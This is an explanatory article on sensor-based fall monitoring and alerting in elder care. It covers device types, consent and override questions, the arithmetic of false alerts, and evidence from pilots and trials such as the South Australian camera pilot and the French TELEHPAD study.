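# Automated monitoring and decision support in elder care: alerts, consent, override rules and human oversight

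## Monitoring and decision-support systems in elder care

Monitoring systems in elder care use sensors and software to follow an older person's movements, sleep, voice or daily routine and notify somebody when something looks wrong. Decision-support systems use the same kind of data to help people decide what to do next, for example by indicating which room to check first at night, whose risk of falling has gone up or whether a nurse should call. Many products do both. Here, "resident" means the older person, whether she lives in a care home or in her own flat, and "responder" means the care worker, relative or call-centre operator who receives the message and has to act on it. An "alert" is the message itself, which warns that something risky may be happening but does not confirm it.

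### Care homes and private homes

In a care home, the responder is nearby but has many residents to look after. Care assistants staff British homes, registered nurses join them where residents need nursing around the clock, and doctors come in from outside (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026, *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection*). At night, much depends on scheduled rounds. At Hartland House, a home in Cumbria, 82 percent of residents could not use the nurse call system, and someone who fell at night might lie on the floor for up to two hours before the next round. Those figures come from Nobi, which sells fall-detecting lamps, and were reported in AT Today's *Smart assistive lamps reduce falls in care home by 84 percent*.

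Private homes have no night rounds. Professional carers may visit for a few hours a week or not at all, and relatives cover the rest, as Congdon (2026) describes in *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?* Telecare is meant for the hours when the older person is alone, and uses sensors and alarms in the home that are linked to a relative or a response service. The responder may be an hour's drive away.

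Falls are the main target in both settings. Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein (2025), in *Robots in Nursing Homes*, give a mean of 1.7 falls per nursing home resident per year and report that 78 percent of older people who fall need help to get up. Gertner and colleagues found 1,249 falls per 1,000 residents per year in records that English care workers entered in an app, mostly in 2018. Their sample paired each resident who had fallen with one who had not and left out bed-bound residents, so the rate describes the sample better than it describes English homes in general. Within the sample, just over half of the falls with a known location happened in the bedroom, and nearly half of the residents who fell did so at least three times within the year. Where staff recorded severity, about 65 percent of falls caused no injury and 2.5 percent caused a major one. Malinsky and colleagues cite a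 far worse figure, with one in ten residents who fall suffering a serious injury. Falls were most common in the morning in the English data and between 2 and 8 p.m. in the American paper, so a device that works only at night would miss many falls in either case.

Dementia is about as common in care homes as falling. In the United States, 41.1 percent of nursing home residents had a diagnosis in 2022, according to the CDC's *Alzheimer Disease* page. *Developing organisational capacity building for person-centred dementia care in nursing homes* gives higher figures of 53 percent, from a meta-analysis of 19 studies, and about 65 percent, from a Swiss report that also counted suspected cases. The figures probably differ in part because the sources count dementia cases differently.

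The case of an ordinary, hypothetical resident raises most of the hard questions about these systems. She is 84, has moderate dementia and lives in a care home. She gets up twice a night, has fallen once, and unplugs the sensor by her bed. Staff have reason to worry, since a meta-analysis cited by Gertner and colleagues found that a previous fall more than doubles the risk of another. Why she unplugs the sensor is less clear. She may dislike it, want the socket for her lamp, or not know what the cable is for.

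### The devices

The oldest devices monitor the bed. According to *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System*, Widder described the Ambularm in 1985, a tether between patient and bed that set off an alarm when the patient tried to leave; an infrared system followed in 1988 and a pressure pad under the sheet in 1993. These position-change alarms sound or notify staff when a person moves in bed, gets up or leaves a chair. Newer sensors under the mattress use changes in pressure to detect whether someone is lying or sitting and to roughly track sleep. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* describes one such product, Toch Sleepsense, which lets staff make a "virtual bed check" by looking up whether a resident is in bed, along with her vital signs.

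Radar monitoring needs no contact with the bed or the body. The unit sends out radio waves, and software works out presence, distance and movement from the reflections. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) compared QUMEA, a Swiss radar system that records no video, with a contact mat beside the bed. Xinhua's *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026) reports that a care home in Shenzhen uses radar together with sensor strips in the beds to detect turning, getting up and falling. For private homes, the Boston company Cherish sells a radar hub that it says works through walls and tracks breathing and pulse. Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora?* reports that a search for a peer-reviewed study of the device found none.

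Cameras give the responder more information but intrude more on privacy. Nobi's lamp contains a camera. After a fall, it sends staff a stick figure showing the resident's position and keeps the footage from the 15 seconds before and after. In May 2025, Somerset Council's *New tech on trial to help reduce falls in Somerset care homes* reported that four homes were to receive the lamps in bedrooms and bathrooms, with money from NHS England. Malinsky and colleagues treat infrared night vision as an answer to the privacy problem, but this is doubtful, at least for thermal images. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* points out that people and their activities remain recognisable in thermal images without further processing.

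Microphones pick up coughing, calls for help and restlessness. Six care homes in Dorset tried Ally Cares' system of sound and motion sensors, which messages workers' handhelds at night, according to BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026). Sensi.AI, which sells listening pods that plug into a wall socket, claims in its press release *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026) to assess more than 100 signals, including emotional distress and cognitive decline. Inferring distress from sound is much more speculative than detecting infections and falls, which leave fairly definite traces.

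Pendants and smartwatches detect falls from the wearer's movements and can call relatives or emergency services. WTOP's *Technology to Prevent Falls for Seniors* (2026) lists them for private buyers alongside bed alarms, doorbell cameras and smart locks. Some also track location. According to LeadingAge's *Possibilities and Pitfalls of AI Monitoring Technologies*, CarePredict's wearable tracks arm movements and location, from which software infers eating or toilet use. Other trackers raise an alarm when the wearer leaves a set area. All these wearables work only if the resident keeps them on and someone charges them.

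Medication dispensers release doses at set times. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) covers a conference discussion of home medication dispensing, an American hospital group's fall alerts and robotic ultrasound of blood vessels. Each of these systems has a different test to pass before its signals lead to better care. In care homes, staff hand out the medicine. Senior Housing News reports that Solera Senior Living, an American operator, is exploring cameras that would document this and warn a medication worker of a possible problem.

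Conversational assistants can both keep older people company and monitor them, though they look less like monitoring than other systems do. ElliQ, a talking desktop device with a screen, reminds its users to take their medicine, and more than 900 older New Yorkers have received one free through a state programme, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). In South Korea, the maker of Hyodol, a talking doll, counts about 14,500 in use. Khaleej Times' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) reports that, with the user's prior consent, recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain go to welfare workers.

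### From sensor to response

When an 84-year-old woman sits up in bed at two in the morning and puts her feet on the floor, a sensor registers a change, perhaps a drop in pressure on the mattress or a new radar reflection. Software has to infer from this signal what she is doing, and the first mistakes occur at this step. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* records that televisions and radios set off some of the systems during trials of four products, which seven homes completed. A family carer in *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* had trouble reading the sensor data from a private home when more than one person was there.

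Malinsky and colleagues propose a robot that would patrol dementia units in the evening and at night. In their plan, the robot's infrared camera scans the room, and software classifies people as on the floor, sitting or standing, or lying in bed. If a resident known to fall often is getting up, the robot turns on a light and plays a message asking her to sit down because help is coming. A tablet rings at the nursing station. A worker answers, sees the room through the camera, talks to the resident, and then either goes to her or sends the robot back on patrol. The system logs the exchange. The team aims to detect at least 95 percent of falls, with at most 10 percent of alerts being false, but the paper contains no results. One of its three authors works for the company that makes the robot.

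Other chains take hours. The Canadian company CHAH combines a mattress pad that measures temperature with a count of bathroom visits. Its founder told Congdon that when both go up, the software flags a possible urinary infection and the company sends a nurse within the hour to test for one. The alert is a prediction made before anyone could see a problem, and the nurse's test checks it.

Alert systems ultimately depend on a person coming to help. They can also change what staff do on quiet nights. Two thirds of the Dorset homes cut their scheduled night checks after the sensors were installed. Residents may well sleep better as a result, but where a home has dropped its rounds, an event that the sensor misses can go unnoticed until morning.

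### How far a system intervenes

One can rank what these systems do by how far they go beyond keeping a record.

| Level | What the system does | In use, on trial or on sale | When the woman of 84 gets up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Stores data for people to look up | Bed-exit counts from a mattress sensor | Two trips appear in the morning's record |
| Remind the resident | Speaks or signals to her alone | ElliQ's medication prompts (Origo) | A recorded voice asks her to wait |
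| Alert staff | Messages a care worker | Ally Cares' handheld alerts (BCP Council) | The night worker comes to her room |
| Alert family | Messages a relative | CHAH's notice of a fall or a stove left on, which also goes to the medical team (Congdon) | Her daughter's phone rings at two |
| Act | Changes something in her surroundings or calls for help unprompted | A robot that phones an emergency number if a fallen resident gives no answer within 10 seconds (Xinhua, quoting the maker) | A light comes on, or a door locks |

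At the top level, automatic action, the system takes a step itself. At lower levels, most of what happens to the resident still depends on how a person responds to the software's conclusion. Alerting family ranks above alerting staff because it sends information to people who are not already caring for the resident that night. In a private home this distinction can disappear, since a daughter may be the only person available to respond.

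The ranking does not measure harm. Hardly anyone would object to a soft light that turns on automatically at two in the morning, but a reminder can be irritating. Kim Choong-ki, who has a Hyodol in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that the nagging annoyed him at first, though he came to like it (*Can AI robots replace family?*). A single product can also have functions at several levels. Nobi's lamp lights the room when a resident sits up, plays a spoken question after a fall, messages staff or family if no answer comes, and can open the door for emergency services. A home that buys it still has to choose which of these functions to switch on for each resident.

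### Two meanings of override

People use the word "override" for two different things. Overriding the system means that a person cancels, pauses or reverses what the system does. Overriding the resident means that staff, relatives or the system go ahead with something the resident has refused.

Some devices let residents silence them. ElliQ has a physical mute button, and one user told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. In care homes, staff usually have this control. Workers can dismiss the patrol robot's alerts from the nursing station or on its screen. Residents or their families can decline to join the study, and the researchers exclude anyone the robot agitates, but the plan gives residents no button to silence it. American operators have begun to write staff authority over AI into policy. At Priority Life Care, Senior Housing News reports,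 AI may inform care decisions but not make them. Such a rule lets staff overrule the software but doesn't specify what happens when a resident disagrees with both.

The second power also belongs mostly to staff and, in private homes, to the relatives who arrange the monitoring, but they do not always use it. One family liked CHAH's system but held back because the mother had dementia and could not actively consent. CHAH's founder presents it as an advantage that residents have nothing to press or wear, but this also means they cannot stop the monitoring by taking off a device.

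When the 84-year-old woman unplugs the bedside sensor, she overrides the system with the only control she can reach. If she means this as a refusal, the night worker who plugs it back in overrides her, whether or not she has capacity for the decision, meaning that she can understand, weigh and communicate it at the time. Her capacity does affect what the worker may do next. If the home then replaces the sensor with a radar unit on the ceiling, it takes away her ability to switch the monitoring off without anyone having to tell her no.

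## How a system decides to raise an alert, and why most alerts can be false

Software that monitors a resident must distinguish dangerous moments from ordinary ones. Developers use fixed rules, trained classifiers and comparisons with the resident's own routine, often combining two or more in one product.

### Rules, classifiers and routines

A fixed rule compares a measurement with a limit that a person chose. For example, the system messages the night worker if an 84-year-old woman has been out of bed for 20 minutes at night. Staff can easily understand and check such a rule, and change it quickly. But the system sends the same alert whether she is lying on the bathroom floor or sitting in her armchair because she can't sleep.

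Developers train a classifier on labelled recordings of falls and ordinary movements. The classifier gives each new movement a score, often the probability that it is a fall, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* describes a system that divided the signal from a phone's sensors into five-second clips. A clip triggered an alert if its acceleration exceeded 2 g, twice the pull of gravity, and a statistical model then gave it a high enough probability of being a fall. Over 2,070 days of recording, the participants reported 37 falls, and the phones detected 27. Six of the ten missed falls never reached 2 g at the phone, in one confirmed case because the person wasn't carrying it. The other four scored too low, and in three of those the person had gone down on one knee.

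Comparison with routine needs no examples of falls. The software forecasts what this resident will do from what she has done before, and measures the gap. If y(t) is the observed value at time t and ŷ(t) the forecast, it flags the moment when

|y(t) − ŷ(t)| > τ

where τ is the threshold. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, use this test on body movements, to catch a sudden attempt to stand up. Over weeks, the same idea works on habits. The woman of 84 usually gets up twice a night, so six trips would stand out. They might mean an infection, or a late pot of tea. A departure from routine is weaker evidence of danger than a body on the floor, and if her health declines slowly the forecast may decline with it, so that no gap ever opens.

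Some systems set fixed limits around a person's routine. *PATROL* describes one that raised an alert when a critical activity, such as taking medicine, was five minutes later than usual, and allowed 30 minutes for other activities. The hard part is knowing the usual time, since few people do things like drinking tea at exactly the same time each day.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real falls that it detects. Specificity is the share of harmless movements that it correctly ignores. Precision is the share of alerts that are true:

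precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

Precision is the share of alerts that are real falls. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* explains that at a precision of 0.5, the responder gets one false alert for every detected fall. People easily confuse precision with specificity, the share of harmless movements that raise no alert, because false alerts lower both. Precision better reflects a night worker's experience, because she sees the alerts but not the thousands of movements the software ignored.

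At the mean rate that Malinsky and colleagues give for nursing homes, 1.7 falls per resident per year, a home with 60 residents would have 102 falls a year, or about 0.28 a day. Suppose the system classifies 3,000 fall-like movements a day, such as people dropping into chairs or bending down for a slipper, with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent.

- True alerts a day: 0.28 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27
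- False alerts a day: 3,000 × 0.005 = 15
- Precision: 0.27 / (0.27 + 15) ≈ 1.7 percent

Staff would answer about 57 false alerts for each true one, even though the detector's specification looks excellent, because falls are rare among the movements the system has to judge. Their share of those movements, called the base rate, is about one in 11,000 here, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless movements produces far more alerts than the falls do.

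The 3,000 movements a day are an assumption, equal to 50 per resident, and the result depends heavily on it. With 300 movements, false alerts drop to 1.5 a day and precision rises to 15 percent. With 30,000, staff would face 150 false alerts a day at a precision of 0.2 percent. Precision also depends on which residents are monitored. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues) reports 1.85 recorded falls a month per resident among people whom homes had chosen for their high risk. Sixty such residents would have between three and four falls a day in total, and the same 15 false alerts would then leave a precision of about 19 percent. This is a good argument for putting sensors in the rooms of people who fall often rather than in every room.

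Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The loose and strict settings in this table are hypothetical, like the 3,000 movements.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts a day | Falls missed a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 98% | 60 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 95% | 99.5% | 15 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Strict | 80% | 99.95% | 1.5 | 20 | 13% |

The best row depends on how a home weighs missed falls against unnecessary trips by staff, and a home with one night worker may reasonably choose differently from a home with four. A seller who advertises that a product detects every fall should also state how many of its alerts are false, since a device that raised an alert at every movement would detect every fall too. High precision is also harder to reach than it sounds. In the home with 60 residents, the patrol robot's target of at most 10 percent false alerts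 would allow only one false alert in about 34 days.

### What happens with real falls

Detectors usually do worse outside the laboratory. In 2012, *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* tested published algorithms on recordings of real falls. Most had a specificity above 94 percent, yet for several of them only 17 to 24 percent of alerts were real falls. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* later found that a specificity of 95.5 percent meant more than five false alarms an hour. Its most promising method detected over 80 percent of falls with one false alarm every two hours, which the paper still described as too many. At that rate, staff would get 720 false alerts a day from 60 residents wearing detectors day and night.

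Test results also depend on who wears the device. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, five young adults wore sensors for more than 28 hours with no false alarms. Nine residents of a long-term care facility then wore them for 214 hours. The system detected the only fall but also raised ten false alarms, so one of its 11 alerts (9 percent) was correct.

A device with low precision can still be useful. The phones in the smartphone study flagged 72 events, of which only 27 were confirmed falls. But they had classified nearly 15 million clips, and a wearer would have been flagged wrongly only about once in 46 days, which most people could tolerate. Staff are worn down by the number of false alerts that reach each of them and the work each one causes, and neither can be worked out from precision alone.

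### The South Australian pilot

From March 2021 to March 2022, the South Australian government tested cameras and microphones in two residential services: Northgate House, which specialises in mental health, and the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. SA Health, the state's health department, hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the pilot. Few examples show the base-rate problem so clearly in a working home, although detection software has changed since then.

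The software looked for falls, screams, calls for help and people who needed assistance. When it detected something, it texted an off-site monitoring centre, which telephoned the home (Crikey, 2022). The centre's operators did not view any footage, according to Ron Alalouff in the security trade site IFSEC Insider. They therefore could not rule out a false alert, so staff had to go and look.

SA Health and the two sites had expected about 10 false alerts a day but got about three times as many, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. Over the year, the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events. Headlines called these alerts false, and the causes PwC identified leave little doubt that most were, though an unverified alert could still have been real. The sites had 57 residents, and 41 of them, or their guardians,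 agreed to recording in the bedroom, according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. The two sites together had about as many residents as the 60-resident home in the worked example, but produced about 33 unverified alerts a day, twice as many as in that example.

Everyday movements and objects caused some of the false alerts. In the pilot's first month, the health minister told parliament that somebody flicking a bin had triggered the sensors (Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2021)). The software also mistook a coat over a chair for a person until the supplier patched it. The worst problem began in October 2021, when the pilot tried to improve the system by adding a "sit fall" alert, which responded to a drop onto one knee. Care workers go down on one knee all day to help people out of chairs, and false alerts jumped.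 The smartphone system, however, missed people who fell to one knee. A motion detector records much the same movement when a carer kneels as when a resident sinks to one knee, and no threshold separates the two well.

The system also missed most real events. Alalouff reports that it detected under 2 percent of them between July and December 2021, and 22 percent in the last three months. A stricter threshold would have reduced false alerts but caught even fewer falls. Choosing between missed falls and false alerts is worthwhile only when the detector can tell falls from other movements reasonably well.

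In the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall. PwC found no evidence that the system had changed the quality or safety of care, but it was cautious about its findings because it had not assessed the technology's capability and thought that more testing beforehand might have helped. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, also could not confirm that detection systems reduce falls. Residents mostly did not mind the false alerts, and some found the extra visits comforting. The two governments that paid for the pilot budgeted 785,000 Australian dollars and spent 839,564. Afterwards the equipment stayed in place, switched off (Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*). Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South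 Australia Oct 2022* (2022) declined to endorse a broad surveillance programme on the evidence then available.

### Newer systems in daily use

Health officials in Lancashire and South Cumbria were similarly disappointed by the low-cost radar sensors they gave care homes in July 2023. The homes reported false fall alerts and considerable alarm fatigue. The officials then bought 800 of Nobi's camera lamps. Capstick and colleagues, a team from the local health service and Lancaster University, published their evaluation in 2026.

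Staff seem to answer these alerts. On average they reached a resident just under three minutes after a recorded fall, although the slowest response took 362 minutes. Of the staff who replied to a survey, 84 percent found the alerts easy to respond to. False alerts still occur, however. Managers wrote that cleaners and care workers set off the lamps, and that a resident could trigger a bed-exit alert by moving an arm or a leg over the side of the bed. Some lamps also missed falls, possibly because of weak Wi-Fi. The report's background chapter repeats a claim of 100 percent accuracy and no missed falls at earlier pilot sites, which is hard to reconcile with what staff say later in the report.

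The key findings in the report's summary cover falls, ambulance calls, response times and savings, but not precision. Readers can't calculate precision from the fall counts either, because these come from the lamps' own records, which the company supplied, and a false alert that nobody corrected could appear there as a fall. The lamps probably do much better than the cameras of 2021, but it is still unclear how many false alerts a worker gets from them in a night.

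### How alert fatigue sets in

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly to alerts, or not at all, after many false or unimportant ones. For *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 nurses on a geriatric hospital ward in Melbourne, whose accounts show how alert fatigue develops stage by stage.

An alarm can interrupt a nurse while she is washing another patient or sorting medicines, and she has to walk to the bed to silence it. One nurse described leaving a colleague to hold up a nearly naked patient in a towel while she answered an alarm. Another said that after answering an alarm, you no longer remember which medicines you have dispensed.

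A worker who answers an alert may find nothing wrong. One nurse guessed that in about 80 percent of cases the patient had only shifted position. That is one person's estimate, but a worker who has it in mind will reasonably conclude that the next alarm is probably false too. False alerts would be even more common in the home with 60 residents. A worker who answers a fifth of all alerts there would find a real fall about once in 19 days, after nearly 60 wasted trips. When she starts finishing her current task before responding, she does so because she has learned that most alerts are false.

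People then start working around the alarms. Nurses on the Melbourne ward sometimes switched them off, though they were not supposed to, and so did patients. When there were too few pagers, nurses left them at the nurses' station and hoped that someone would notice. A true alert may then reach nobody, however high the sensitivity advertised by the manufacturer.

Alert fatigue means that workers who could respond to an alert no longer expect to find anything when they get there. It differs from overload, where workers believe the alert but can't come. The South Australian health minister blamed fatigue and spoke of the boy who cried wolf, but PwC's finding that staff were unable to answer every alert fits overload just as well. The difference matters because an extra night worker relieves overload but doesn't make the alerts more believable.

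True alerts can cause fatigue too. If the 84-year-old woman gets up to use the toilet and the system reports a bed exit, the alert is true because she did leave her bed, but the night worker may have had no reason to come. Bed-exit alerts with high precision can therefore still exhaust a home's staff.

### Four remedies and their costs

A better model can provide much of the benefit people hope to get from personal thresholds, which seem the obvious place to start because false alerts cluster around a few people. Of the nine residents who wore the fall sensors, three had no false alarms, and two had three or four each. *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* found a larger gap among three people at home. With a simple threshold set to catch 90 percent of falls, two of them would have had fewer than five false alarms a day, and the third would have had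 357. A trained classifier reduced the third person's false alarms to 4.6 a day.

The residents who need a personal threshold also bear its risks. In South Australia, people who moved about their rooms a lot or often cried out set off more alerts. If a home makes the system less sensitive for a woman who shouts every evening, it will also be more likely to miss her shouting because she has fallen. For new residents, the home has no history on which to base the settings.

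A second sensor can check the first. Suppose the home with 60 residents adds one that confirms 95 percent of real falls and rejects 90 percent of the false alerts. False alerts drop from 15 a day to 1.5, and precision rises from under 2 percent to about 14 percent. Because a fall now has to pass both tests, the home misses about 10 falls a year instead of 5. These figures assume that the two sensors make mistakes independently. Two cameras would both mistake a kneeling carer for a fallen resident. A pressure pad that still registers the resident in bed would correct a camera that had mistaken somebody else for her. How the supplier combines the sensors also matters. The South Australian system had cameras and microphones, but it raised visual alerts and audio alerts. A system that responds to either sensor will produce more false alerts than one that requires both to agree.

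A responder who can see the room before setting off can check an alert as a second sensor would, and usually does it better. But this reduces the resident's privacy, because somebody looks into the bedroom every time the software raises a false alert.

A system can delay its alert after an apparent fall, for example by a minute, and send nothing if the person gets up. This would remove many alerts about carers who kneel briefly, and would spare residents visits they don't need. But getting up doesn't prove that someone is unhurt. Capstick and colleagues describe a resident who was on her feet when staff arrived and denied having fallen. The lamp's images showed that she had, and she was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding after a knock more dangerous. Another woman's bruises were unexplained until the lamp showed that she regularly fell at night and got herself back to bed. A system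 that cancelled the alert whenever a resident got up would have hidden both cases. It would be better for the system to downgrade the urgent alert to an entry that staff must read in the morning, and to use no delay for people on blood thinners.

A system can use the waiting time to ask the resident a question aloud, as Nobi's lamp does after a fall. *PATROL* notes that in an emergency the resident may be physically unable to respond, so the system must treat silence as a reason to send help. The decision is harder when a resident with dementia says she is fine, and software that accepts her answer has in effect made a clinical judgement.

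### Language models that read context

The hybrid system that Nahid and colleagues built goes further than a delay by taking into account who is moving, how much help that person needs and where the nurses are. Fixed rules do the first sorting, then GPT-4, a language model, does the final sorting.

Software first reduces the people in a video to moving skeletons and flags a resident who seems about to stand up. The rules then discard the alert if the movement isn't urgent, if the resident is fully dependent and so already has a nurse beside her, or if no nurse could reach her in time. For the alerts that remain, the system calculates a delay,

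D = 0.5(1 − u) + 0.25r + 0.25c

where u is the urgency of the movement on a scale from 0 to 1, r the share of nurses on duty who are busy, and c a value for the resident's condition, which gives medium-priority residents a longer delay than high-priority ones. The team chose the weights by hand. Finally, the program puts the details into a fixed text template, and GPT-4 returns a priority and the name of the nurse who should go. If she doesn't acknowledge the alert, the system tries the next one.

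The hybrid reached an accuracy of 98 percent, compared with 78 percent for rules alone and 21 percent for a baseline that alerted every nurse, and it cut the average number of alerts per nurse by 72.5 percent. But the team tested it on recorded video of lunchtimes, taken over seven days in three dining rooms of one Japanese dementia care home, with 28 residents and four nurses. The data don't cover nights or bedrooms, and no nurse had to act on the system's alerts.

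The comparison also favors the hybrid more than it first appears to. With four nurses, sending each alert to one of them instead of all four cuts the average load by 75 percent, even if the software suppresses no alerts. The accuracy figures mostly measure whether the system chose the right nurse. Choosing well is useful because the other three can carry on with their work. But the figures are much weaker evidence of whether a resident was really in danger when the alert went out, and using a newer model than GPT-4 would not change that.

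The rule about distance would need the most care in a real home. It drops an alert when no nurse can arrive before the resident stands up, which makes sense if the alert's only purpose is to prevent the fall. But at two in the morning, with one worker at the far end of the building, it would suppress the alert about the 84-year-old woman just when nobody is near enough to hear her fall. The system logs discarded alerts for later review. Nahid and colleagues leave night monitoring to future research and write that real use would also require a way for staff to override the system.

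## Whether alerts prevent falls and delay moves into care

Even a true alert is useful only if the responder's arrival changes what happens to the resident. Most organisations that deploy these systems assume that it does. Care homes buy sensors to prevent falls, and councils install telecare in the hope that people can stay in their own homes for longer. Researchers planning a large English trial of telecare noted in *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* that its supporters claimed it delayed or prevented moves into residential care, but that the evidence for this was limited.

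An alert can prevent a fall if a worker arrives while the resident is still getting up, but there is rarely much time. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study in which hospital staff took 65 seconds on average to respond when no nurse was already in the room. By then, a resident who got up to use the toilet may be halfway there. A detector that reacts only once someone is on the floor cannot prevent that fall.

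An alert that does not prevent a fall can still shorten the time a person lies on the floor, which matters in itself. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025) cites 50 percent higher mortality in the six months after a fall that left someone on the ground for more than an hour. Frail people are more likely both to remain on the floor for a long time and to die, so faster help would not remove the whole difference. Alerts plausibly bring faster help, given the average response of under three minutes in Lancashire. Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعزز الطمأنينة ويقلص المخاطر في دور الرعاية*, which relays a BBC report, quotes a care home resident in Dorset who fell out of bed and said that the sensors detected his fall very quickly and that he might have stayed on the floor longer without them. The gain is hard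 to measure against a comparison group, because in a room without a sensor nobody knows when the resident fell.

Alerts might also prevent later falls. If the record shows that the woman slips on her way to the toilet at two, a worker can offer to take her at half past one. In that case the benefit comes from what staff do the next day, and knowing how she fell matters more than reaching her within a minute.

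### Night-time cameras in three French nursing homes

Sawadogo and colleagues' TELEHPAD trial is the most direct test of fall alerts in care homes. The researchers randomly assigned 213 residents of three nursing homes in and around Limoges to have a camera system in their rooms (104 people) or not (109). The residents were nearly 88 years old on average, and their mean score of 16 on a 30-point test of memory and thinking is typical of moderate dementia.

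The system ran every night from 8 pm to 7 am. When it detected a fall, it sent a message to the staff's phones and computers, and staff could see a still image of the room. It switched off when a worker came in and registered her presence. If the cause of a fall was unclear, a committee could allow a geriatrician to watch the recording. The geriatrician could then correct a hazard or change the resident's care plan.

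Over 12 months, the researchers reported 0.24 serious falls per resident in the camera group and 0.49 in the control group. In the camera group, 20.2 percent of residents had at least one serious fall, compared with 33.0 percent in the control group (p = 0.034). If the cameras had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Less serious falls were also less common, at 0.84 per resident in the camera group and 1.09 in the control group.

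The researchers counted a fall as serious if it was followed by an injury, dehydration, pressure sores or another problem on a list from the French health authority. They left out one item on that list, lying on the ground for more than an hour, because staff could seldom tell how long a resident in the control group had been there. The trial therefore can't show whether the cameras shortened the time residents spent on the floor, which is the benefit one would most expect from them.

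Its main result also depends on how one counts dropouts. Only 164 of the 213 residents stayed for the full year, as some died and others changed rooms or left the home. The camera group lost 31 people and the control group 18. The published falls seem to come only from those who stayed, but the researchers divided them by the number of people originally assigned, as though the dropouts had never fallen. This makes the cameras look better because more people dropped out of the camera group.

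| | Camera group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Residents assigned | 104 | 109 |
| Residents followed for the year | 73 | 91 |
| Had a serious fall, share of those assigned | 20.2% | 33.0% |
| Had a serious fall, share of those followed | 28.8% | 39.6% |
| Had any fall, share of those followed | 47.9% | 65.9% |
| Falls at night | 58 | 76 |
| Falls at other times | 54 | 96 |

Among the residents followed, the difference in serious falls could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 on the same statistical test). The difference in falls of any kind is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02). However, neither calculation corrects for dropout, and the residents who dropped out may have differed between the groups, which would upset the balance that random assignment created.

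Everyone involved knew which rooms had cameras, which may have affected how staff recorded falls. Sawadogo and colleagues suspect that workers who distrusted the system looked harder for falls in the control group. They cite a 2021 study in which only 12 percent of nursing home professionals called such a system a support in their work and 76 percent were not prepared to buy it for a relative, largely because of false alerts. But cameras also detect falls at night that nobody would otherwise have noticed, which should raise the count in the camera group. The published figures don't show which error was larger.

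The camera group had 58 night falls against 76 in the control group, and 54 falls at other times against 96. Per resident followed, that is about 5 percent fewer falls at night and 30 percent fewer during the rest of the day, when the cameras were mostly off. This is puzzling, because if the night-time alerts prevented falls, the gap between the groups should be widest at night. The cameras may have detected night falls that staff would otherwise have missed, which could have hidden part of a real reduction. Chance may also have played a part, since the share of falls that happened at night did not differ significantly between the groups.

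The case reviews would explain the pattern better than the alerts do. If a geriatrician sees that loose slippers or a new sleeping pill is causing a resident's falls, correcting that should make her safer by day as well as at night. Sawadogo and colleagues describe the cameras' effect on prevention as indirect, because staff detect minor falls and then start a personal prevention programme to avert serious ones. Homes can also do much of this work without cameras. ARC East Midlands' *Reducing falls in care homes* reports that Action Falls, a programme of risk checklists, guidance and staff training, reduced falls by 43 percent in a randomised trial. ARC East Midlands paid for research on the programme and now promotes it, but the trial still makes it harder to credit the French result to the cameras. A trial could settle the matter by giving both groups the same review after every known fall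 and only one group the cameras.

### Taking alarms away from hospital wards

Position-change alarms have a longer record of trials, mostly in hospitals. Pu and colleagues trace these trials back to 1993, when one with 70 patients found no significant effect on falls, although nurses, patients and families accepted the device well. In 2018, a Cochrane systematic review of the available trials still found the evidence uncertain. None of the trials that Pu and colleagues cite found fewer falls, whether the alarms were used alone or as part of a larger programme.

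In *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, Mileski, Brooks and colleagues (2019) reviewed 28 articles and sorted their arguments for and against alarms. The most common objection was that alarms don't work on their own. The review also lists many favourable statements, especially about residents with cognitive impairments. However, it counts how often articles mention a theme, which measures opinion in the literature and can't be used to estimate how many falls an alarm would prevent in a care home.

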